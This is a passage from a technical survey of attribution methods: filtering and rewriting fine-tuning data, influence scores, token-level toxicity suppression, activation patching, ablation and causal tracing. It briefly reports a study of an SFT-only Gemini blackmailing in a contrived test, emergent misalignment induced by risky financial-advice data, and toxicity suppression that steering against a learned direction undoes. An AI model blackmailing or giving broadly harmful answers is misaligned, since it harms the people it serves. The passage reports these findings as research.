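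Rosser and Lee ran two further experiments to test whether the relevant documents were needed. In the first, they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold formatting and to validate feelings were weaker than after fine-tuning on the full dataset, and refusal didn't increase.

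In the second experiment, they edited the data instead of filtering it. Bold text is easy to identify because a pair of asterisks marks it, so they removed the asterisks from the training documents and retrained the model. The share of answers containing bold text didn't fall. This is their most surprising result, because the experiment didn't rely on an attribution method, which could have picked the wrong documents.

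This is also the most doubtful result. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of it, and that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding documents. In the replication, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, whereas in the original experiment the figure rose from 29% to 96%. The reader thought different test questions might explain the discrepancy and warned that the replication could be subtly wrong. If the higher starting figure is right, fine-tuning increased the use of bold much less than it seemed to, so any edit had less to remove.

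Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a research update from June 2026, reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly for Gemini too. The update examines three traits of an SFT-only version of Gemini: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Other models lack these traits, which makes them harder to attribute to a style that all chatbots share.

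### The exception, and a test with a known cause

For refusal, both removing and adding the highest-ranked documents had the expected effect. Removing the documents that the probe or the grading model ranked highest led to less refusal than removing random documents did. Rosser and Lee then added the top-scoring 25% of documents to the training data of the model trained only on coding, which had not learned to refuse. With these documents, the model learned to refuse, and did so more than the model trained on everything except the top 10%.

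The methods may have failed on the other behaviours because they are bad at finding relevant documents. To check this, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on the mixture had this effect, but training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. Rosser and Lee then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

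| Method of choosing | Share of the financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based scores | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Grading by a language model | 97.3% | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0% |

The probe and the grading model removed all or nearly all of the effect, so at least these two methods can find a cause when there is a distinct one. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which is about as large as the sampling error with 800 graded answers per model. It also removed more of the financial examples than the activation-based scores did, yet left twice as much misalignment. The number of offending documents removed therefore does not fully predict the effect, perhaps because some documents matter much more than others,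 though differences between training runs could also be responsible.

This test was much easier than the real one. Half of the data caused the problem, that half all came from one source on one subject, and each method removed exactly as many documents as there were bad ones. A method could pass by recognising financial advice. In an ordinary SFT dataset, the documents that make a model present both sides of an issue have no comparable feature that identifies them.

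The grading model's prompt might also have been poorly suited to some behaviours. Its instructions were to ignore a document's topic, look for indirect signs such as excessive compliance or hedging, and score most ordinary coding answers zero. These instructions make sense for misalignment, but a grader following them could easily miss documents that teach a model to use bold. But the prompt can't explain why the other methods failed, or why the same habits appeared after training on coding alone.

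### Elicited or taught

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the documents. Or the model might already have the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and fine-tuning might mainly get it to adopt that persona more consistently. In that case, almost any assistant-like data would work.

A hypothetical calculation shows how elicitation can look like learning. Rosser and Lee graded 14.5% of the model's answers as usable answers from an assistant before SFT, and 49% after their shortened SFT. Suppose that in both models 60% of the usable answers present both sides, and no other answers do. Then 8.7% of all answers present both sides before SFT and 29.4% do after. The share more than triples, although the model has learned nothing about presenting both sides. Deleting every document that presents both sides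 would leave the increase intact, because training on the coding problems also makes the model answer like an assistant. Any document in the dataset can then substitute for any other, so this is the two-document problem from the start of this section with 25,000 documents.

A behaviour attributed to OLMo's SFT data could plausibly survive that data's removal because the model may have already learned it during mid-training. Before SFT, OLMo is mid-trained on 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. These include data from Tulu 3, a collection from which OLMo's developers later drew SFT data.

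Rosser and Lee ran several tests of the elicitation hypothesis. In one, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", a word it often opens with when reasoning through a question. In another, they counted only its usable assistant answers. Both brought its measured behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap closed completely for some habits, but a reasonable gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three habits that were weaker after training on coding alone.

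Rosser and Lee also took answers from OLMo's published SFT model, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue it. The mid-trained model went on to show most of the behaviours too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so they concluded that SFT had taught those two.

However, the elicitation hypothesis does not easily explain why the model validates feelings. If SFT taught this behaviour, and only about 0.2% of the documents contain the typical wording, filtering should have had a good chance of removing it, but it survived. Elicitation may well explain the both-sides habit and the liberal lean, but validation seems to need the other explanation, that many documents without the typical wording each teach it a little. For example, a warm tone in an answer about a broken program could plausibly teach it. Rosser and Lee say that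 confirming their account would take further work.

Readers of the post raised other objections. One thought the title mildly misleading, and the person who replied conceded that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. Another pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its SFT data, which blurs the boundary between the two stages. If a model has already seen similar examples in mid-training, removing examples from its SFT data is a poor test of whether they matter.

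Rosser and Lee repeated key experiments on a version of OLMo without mid-training. They had to fine-tune it for four times as long to get a coherent assistant, which then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings at 10%, and training only on narrow data reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. The elicitation hypothesis predicts both changes for a model with a less developed persona. But the retrained models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, so worse fine-tuning may explain some of filtering's apparent success.

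A third reader compared the findings with phantom transfer, in which a model picks up a preference, such as one for Catholicism, from data even after researchers have removed every example that seems to express it. This reader suspected that the features that bring out a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret. The reply was that each document probably leans slightly towards Catholicism in a way a real expert could spot. The disagreement matters because a better grader could find the signal by reading only if it is in the meaning of the text.

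### What a failed removal refutes

If removing a set of documents leaves a behaviour unchanged, that counts only against the prediction that training without them, with everything else the same, would weaken the behaviour. The documents may still be able to teach it, as in the two-document example.

A behaviour that survives the removal of data doesn't refute an influence score, because the score estimates the effect of a much smaller change. But this defence depends on evidence that the score is accurate for that smaller change, since removal would also fail if the score were simply wrong. To tell a redundant document from an irrelevant one, researchers have to test the same documents with an intervention other than removal.

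In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed what selected training examples teach. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for 64,000 SFT examples, measuring abstention by the likelihood of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions. They then selected 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. The scores predicted that the top examples strengthened abstention and the bottom ones weakened it.

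Luo and colleagues tried four interventions on each group and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the training loss
- keeping the questions but replacing the responses with statements that the model can't answer reliably
- keeping the questions but replacing the responses with ones that agree to comply

The influence scores predict the effects of deleting examples or doubling their weight, at least for small changes. In all four models, the actual effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were in the opposite direction to the prediction. Neither varying the extra weight nor selecting more or fewer examples produced a consistent pattern.

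Rewriting worked much better. Models abstained more when the responses were rewritten to abstain, and less when they were rewritten to comply. Both effects were mostly larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples, and they generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

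| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten to abstain | Top-scoring examples rewritten to abstain | Bottom-scoring examples rewritten to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%. But the change was more specific than a general reluctance to answer, because it was largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the scores. For questions with missing context, the selected examples had no consistent advantage over random ones.

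### Leverage without a confirmed prediction

The selected examples clearly had leverage, in the sense that changing their responses changed the behaviour a lot. It is tempting to conclude that the influence scores were right all along and deletion was too weak a test. Luo and colleagues explicitly reject this reading, and the formula shows why. Moving an example's weight of $1/n$ from the old version $z$ to a rewritten version $\tilde z$ changes the behaviour measure $f$ by approximately

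$$\frac{1}{n}\big(I_f(\tilde z)-I_f(z)\big)$$

The ranking uses only $I_f(z)$, the score of the original example. The effect of rewriting the example also depends on $I_f(\tilde z)$, which varies with the new response the researcher writes.

In the four-example regression, deleting one copy of (3, 3) lowers the slope by 0.08, and doubling its weight raises it by 0.03. Replacing it with (3, −3) lowers the slope from 0.9 to zero, because the new example cancels the remaining copy. Redundancy protects the slope against deletion but not against an opposing example. Replacing one copy of (1, 0) with (1, −1), which also fits a slope of −1, lowers the slope by only 0.05, even though (1, 0) and (3, 3) have influence scores of the same size. Leverage here comes from the size of $x$, which the influence score does not show.

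So the finding that influence scores picked out good examples to rewrite is empirical and does not follow from the theory. The results in the table also cast doubt on whether the sign of the scores is meaningful. Rewriting the bottom-scoring examples to abstain raised abstention, as expected if their original responses discouraged it. But rewriting the top-scoring examples also raised abstention, even though their scores implied that the original responses already encouraged it. Rewriting worked about as well when Luo and colleagues ranked the examples by the absolute value of their scores.

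A simpler explanation is that both ends of the ranking contain questions relevant to abstention. One top-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response declines to give one. A bottom-scoring example is a question about two obscure pieces of music, and the original response confidently compares them. Teaching a model to abstain on such questions should help more than teaching it to abstain on a random coding problem, whether or not the original examples affected it.

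Luo and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using a probe to find the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the responses in these examples to comply had about as large an effect, at least at first, as doing the same to the examples selected by influence scores. Rewriting them to abstain added little, probably because many already abstained. Influence scores also outperformed TRAK, gradient similarity and several simpler ways of choosing examples. They therefore seem to pick more useful examples than relevance alone would, perhaps relevant questions whose responses leave room for change.

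Results for refusing harmful requests were similar but less clear. On one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, OLMo2-7B's safety score rose from 0.79 with the original data to 0.88 after Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-scoring examples as refusals. This change also halved the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Rewriting the top-scoring examples as compliant responses lowered the safety score to 0.33, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.35, so the choice of examples hardly mattered in that case.

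The experiment supports developers using influence scores to decide which responses to rewrite, at least for behaviours with an obvious opposite. It does not support using the scores to predict what would happen without the examples, because those predictions failed when the examples were deleted.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude because a mostly harmless document can contain one abusive sentence, and deleting it also removes everything else the model could learn from it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested document removal. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered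 it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

High-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation that matter for any text, so Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. They also selected tokens instead of whole documents. Because the loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, they could split the document's score into one score per token. They favoured documents with many high-scoring tokens, added one neighbouring token on each side of those they selected, and stopped at 2% of all tokens.

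The selected tokens stay in the text, but training treats them differently. If $T$ is the set of selected positions, the loss on a document becomes

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1. With $\lambda=0$ the selected tokens have a weight of 0, so the model still reads them as context but doesn't learn to produce them. With $\lambda=1$ their weight is −1, and training actively makes them less likely. To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest score that a toxicity classifier gave, and averaged this over the prompts. For Pythia-410M, the results were:

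| Weight on the selected 2% of tokens | Average highest toxicity |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.57 |
| 0 (ignored) | 0.30 |
| −1 (penalised) | 0.14 |
| Below −1 | Above 0.80 |

Ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved toxicity. This was slightly better than replacing every document that the toxicity classifier flagged, which gave 0.36. So influence scores can identify data whose absence changes a behaviour. Toxicity may suit the method better than the habits in Rosser and Lee's study, because it depends heavily on particular words that few harmless sentences contain. Coalson and colleagues used both a smaller unit and a better score, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement over document removal.

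The penalty reduced toxicity further, but it is a different intervention from removal because it teaches the model to avoid toxic tokens, which removing them does not. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0 to −1 reduced toxicity each time, but a straight-line prediction from those results would fail below −1, where training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly (last row of the table).

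The penalty made the larger models somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia-1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama 3.2-1B. The same toxicity classifier selected the examples for computing influence and scored the results, which could have made the method look more effective than it was. However, Pythia-1B's average score also fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on a second classifier, which detects implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

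Coalson and colleagues also took the average difference between the penalised Pythia-1B's final-layer activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, and added multiples of it while the model generated text. In the ordinary model, adding more of this difference steadily raised toxicity. In the penalised model, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it raised toxicity to the maximum. They concluded that the penalised model reduces toxicity at least partly through a learned direction in its activations that suppresses toxic text. If so, the model can still produce toxic text when something interferes with that direction. We would not expect this of a model that had never learned to produce such text.

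## What do ablating, swapping and scaling activations show about a trained model?

Researchers can intervene on a trained model by deleting an activation, swapping in one from another run, multiplying it by a number, or adding a direction to it, as Coalson and colleagues did with the penalised Pythia-1B. In each case they change the activation $h$ of one component, let the later layers recompute with the same weights, and record how far the behaviour measure $f$ moves from its normal value $f(h)$.

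### What takes the activation's place

| Operation | Replacement for $h$ | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | $f(0)-f(h)$ |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation $\bar h$ over many inputs | $f(\bar h)-f(h)$ |
| Resampled ablation | Its activation on inputs $x'$ drawn at random | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(h(x'))]-f(h)$ |
| Activation patching | Its activation $h'$ on one chosen, contrasting input | $f(h')-f(h)$ |
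| Activation scaling | $\alpha h$, for some number $\alpha$ | $f(\alpha h)-f(h)$ |

A standard test case for patching is indirect object identification. Given "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", a good model predicts "Anne". Researchers measure this preference as the logit of "Anne" minus the logit of "Tom". They run the model on the sentence with the names exchanged, store one attention head's activation, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the preference for "Anne" shrinks, the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

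What an ablation measures depends partly on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a head outputs the same vector on every input, and later layers rely on it. Zero ablation removes that vector and may do a lot of damage. Mean ablation, resampled ablation and patching all replace the vector with itself, so they have no effect. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures reliance on the head's whole output, while the other methods measure reliance on how that output varies across inputs.

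Activation scaling multiplies a component's activation by a factor $\alpha$, which can vary continuously. The model is unchanged at $\alpha=1$, and setting $\alpha=0$ is zero ablation. Values above 1 strengthen the component's contribution, and negative values reverse it.

### The slope and the removal

Patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a first-order estimate:

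$$f(h')-f(h)\approx\nabla f(h)\cdot(h'-h)$$

A single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, gives $\nabla f(h)$ for all the components at once. For zero ablation $h'=0$, so the estimate is $-\nabla f(h)\cdot h$. The same product appears when we differentiate with respect to the scaling factor:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(\alpha h)\Big|_{\alpha=1}=\nabla f(h)\cdot h$$

The popular score "gradient times activation" is therefore the rate at which the behaviour changes as one begins to scale the component up or down. It equals the effect of removing the component only if $f$ is linear between $h$ and zero.

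If $f(h)=h^2$ and $h=3$, the gradient is 6, so gradient times activation is 18. Ablating the activation lowers the output from 9 to 0, an effect of 9. The gradient score is accurate for a small change, such as scaling the activation by 0.9, which lowers the output by 1.71 compared with a predicted 1.8. But extending the same slope to $h=0$ predicts an output of −9, even though $h^2$ is never negative.

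The missing part is the curvature. With $\delta=h'-h$ and $H$ for the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the activation (not of the training loss with respect to the weights, as in influence functions), a better estimate is

$$f(h')-f(h)\approx\nabla f(h)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

In the example, the extra term is $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 9=9$, which turns the predicted change of −18 into the true −9. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose this correction, which takes one additional backward pass per component. Where the patch is too large for a single correction, they split it into several smaller steps. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, measuring the average error on the five components with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results:

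| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction worked well for indirect objects on two of these models, made the estimates worse on the third until they used smaller steps, and hardly helped with factual recall. Errors of this size can change which components look important. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature depends mostly on the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature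 of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so you can't tell whether a component's score is reliable by inspecting that component alone.

Gradients can also miss an important component entirely. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. One is saturation. If a head's attention scores for two positions are 10 and 0, it puts 99.995% of its attention on the first. Patching the 10 down to 0 would cut that share to 50%, but the slope at 10 is so small that the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. The other is cancellation, where a component's direct contribution to the output and its effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the true values are +5 and −4, but the gradient estimates the second as −5, the estimated total is 0 instead of 1.

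In a GPT-2 example, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Exact patching on some prompts can therefore correct the estimates on others. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%. But Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components don't establish the effect of changing many components together.

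### Learning how much to scale

Earlier researchers had found an influential head by other means and then scaled its output. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, instead learned a multiplier for every layer and token position at once. They write the new activation as

$$\tilde h=h\,(1+\beta\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learned number for that location and $\beta$ sets the strength and direction of the whole intervention. In this notation $\alpha=0$ means no change, and ablation requires $\beta\alpha=-1$. They trained the numbers by gradient descent with three aims:

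- **Effective.** The right answer should beat a chosen wrong answer when $\beta=1$ and lose to it when $\beta=-1$.
- **Faithful.** The model's probabilities over all tokens should stay close to the original ones.
- **Minimal.** Most of the learned numbers should be near zero.

These aims conflict because an intervention that flips the answer has to change the probabilities, and so incurs some of the penalty for being unfaithful. Stoehr and colleagues therefore trained many versions with different weights on the aims and looked at the best trade-offs.

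They used the indirect-object task and a conflicting-facts task, in which the prompt claims that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital. They compared scaling with steering vectors, which add a learned vector at each location and so can change an activation's direction as well as its size. On a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, intervening once per layer requires 912 learned numbers for scaling and about 1.46 million for steering vectors.

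Scaling and steering vectors each supplied about half of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, while scaling supplied about 85% of those between effectiveness and minimality. Steering vectors could still be much more effective. In one comparison on the capitals task, where a perfect score is 0, steering vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts and scaling scored −1.57. When the researchers reworded the prompt template, both did badly, scoring −2.16 and −2.66 respectively. A version of scaling that computes each multiplier from the activation itself, and so also works on prompts of different lengths, scored −2.10.

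The multipliers were easier to interpret than the vectors. They tended to strengthen activations at the right answer's position in the prompt and weaken those at the wrong answer's. Stoehr and colleagues also fitted steering vectors to the same prompt five times and got different directions each time, although the changes in length were more consistent. On one prompt, they used scores from activation patching and attribution patching as multipliers, without any training, and these could also flip the answer. This is modest evidence that an attribution can predict the effect of a different intervention.

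The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks were synthetic. Matryoshka attribution, a 2026 method from a separate line of research on learned masks, also fits one number per component and has since worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Activations that normal inputs don't produce

An ablated model may be in a state it never reached in training. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to masking pixels, and it also applies to activations inside the network. Zero is often an unusual value for a component's output. An activation resampled from another text is normal for that component, but its combination with the other activations may not be, because the rest of the network is processing a different text.

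Normalisation layers make this problem concrete. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final activations by a number $S$ that measures their overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show what follows when a researcher ablates a head in the last layer, so that no other component can react. If $S'$ is the size after ablation and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution to the right token's logit, then

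$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.2 of it. If ablation shrinks the activations so that $S/S'=1.02$, the rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.204, so deleting a helpful head raises the logit by about 0.1. In practice, for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resampled ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

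### When other components compensate

Suppose a model's output is $A+B$, where component A normally outputs 1 and a later component B makes up any shortfall, so $B=\max(0,1-A)$. In a normal run, B outputs 0 and the total is 1. Ablating A raises B to 1, so the total stays the same. Ablating B doesn't change the total either. Both components therefore get an ablation score of zero, although ablating them together reduces the output to 0. To see A's contribution, a researcher has to hold B at 0 while ablating A, which reduces the output to 0.

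Something similar happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that rewards having a backup by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

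Rushing and Nanda then looked for compensation after ablating single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary pretraining text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit after resampled ablation. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed compensation on average. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding what the head had contributed. They estimate that perhaps 30% of it comes from normalisation alone, which can divide by a smaller number after the ablation and so hide part of the loss. A small ablation effect therefore need not mean that the model has learned a backup for the head.

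The direct effect measures what a component contributes in the normal run, while the ablation effect measures what the trained model loses without it. Neither measures the effect of removing several components together, for the same reason that scores for single documents can't be added up. Testing every combination of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs.

### Several explanations for the same results

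Suppose a model outputs 1 when components A and B both output 1, and 0 when a researcher ablates either or both. Two rules fit these results: $A\times B$ and the minimum of A and B. Weakening one component at a time doesn't distinguish them, since halving A gives 0.5 under both. Halving both components does, giving 0.25 under the product and 0.5 under the minimum, as does doubling A alone, which gives 2 under the product and 1 under the minimum. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would always lead to different observations, so the rule isn't identifiable from ablating components or weakening them one at a time.

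Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this is the common cause of many of the field's failures. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar control by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

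The probe can succeed because a random network still turns different words into different activations. Its success would be misleading only if taken as evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, or used it. The control also tests only correlations and probes, so Méloux and colleagues rely on other work for interventions such as ablation and patching. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm by swapping activations can, in general, succeed on random networks too.

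Méloux and colleagues suggest at least repeating each analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider this a very easy test to pass, and it wouldn't distinguish the product from the minimum in the example above, because a trained network might really follow either rule.

Another remedy is to state one's assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind typical claims from activation patching: the chosen components include every pathway that matters, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. The example with B as a backup violates the second assumption. They also describe a study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching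 the direction thought to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

Lin and Liu then checked whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them partially, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim without saying why it would be, and three more did so in part. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted validation for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

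The larger audit adds little because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract could hardly contain a dedicated section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but one person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. It does show that prominent papers leave these assumptions unstated, which fits the overstatement that Joshi and colleagues found, though the assumptions may still be true.

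### Learning attributions from interventions

If gradient scores predict interventions badly, one can train the scores to predict them well. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a learned score and improve the scores as follows:

1. Pick a random budget $k$, the number of components to leave alone.
2. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher scores getting higher weights.
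3. Replace each component's activation $h$ with a mixture, $\alpha h+(1-\alpha)h'$, where $h'$ is its activation on a contrasting input.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

The mixture in the third step is activation scaling when $h'=0$, and ordinary patching when the weights are only 0 and 1. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores must rank the components so that the top ten, the top hundred and so on all work as well as possible. The components also change together during training, so the scores can account for compensation that testing one component at a time would miss.

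The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark patches everything outside the top-ranked components and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The method averaged 5.6, and the next best entry scored 1.95. A ranking whose top components exactly reproduced the full model's preference, however many were kept, would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the partly patched models favoured the right answer far more strongly than the original did, perhaps because the patches removed components that lowered that preference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score can exceed full recovery and add a second measure, which checks only whether the model still prefers the right answer and gives more credit to small sets of components. On that measure, their method beat or came close to integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient along the path between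 two activations. In the $h^2$ example, that average gives the correct 9.

The experiments show that a learned ranking can predict the effects of a large family of interventions on new inputs for a task. None of those interventions changes the trained weights. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, by mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base version, and traced refusal to a small share of the weight changes. But this mixing combines two models that have already been trained, so it doesn't test how a model would have turned out if training had been unable to change those weights.

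### Building a model whose attributions are exact

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of the attribution method. At the company Guide Labs, they trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred during training.

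For inputs, the mask token provides the second property, since masked words are familiar to this model and a vector of zeros would not be. However, the attributions come from integrated gradients between the mask and the word, and the points in between are blends of two embeddings that ordinary training doesn't supply. A word's score therefore isn't guaranteed to match the effect of masking it exactly.

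For concepts, it is exact. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state into three parts that add up:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts with human-readable labels, from a library of over 33,000. $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step from $\bar h$ to the logits is linear, so each concept's contribution to a logit is its activation times a fixed number. If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and that number is 2.5, it contributes 2.0 to the logit, and setting its activation to zero removes exactly that amount.

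The guarantee covers only edits at this last step, with the other parts held fixed. Because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over, recomputing it after the edit would put back everything the edit removed. When Madsen and colleagues steer the model's writing, they also add a concept's vector in earlier layers, and its effect then passes through non-linear computation that the exact formula doesn't describe. Still, they show that a model can have this property without giving up much performance. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

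Steerling-8B also connects its outputs to training data, but only by retrieving passages with similar representations. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim these passages influenced the output. A concept's exact contribution also doesn't predict what a model trained without that concept's label would do. Training pushes the unlabelled part $\hat u$ to represent whatever the labelled concepts leave out. If developers dropped a label from the training data, the same information might well move into $\hat u$, and the model's answers could change little.

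## Does finding where a behaviour is computed show where to edit or train?

Activation patching might show that a model's answer "Seattle" depends heavily on layer 6. Someone might conclude that layer 6 stores the fact. This is a localisation, a claim that a behaviour or piece of knowledge sits in a particular part of the model. They might then predict that layer 6 is the best place to edit to change the answer. Patching doesn't test that prediction, because it never changes the weights. Researchers have tested it mainly on simple facts, which they can edit one at a time.

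### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for locating facts, causal tracing, together with a method for editing them, ROME. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
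2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation $h$ from the clean run, and let the later layers recompute.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, }h\text{ restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

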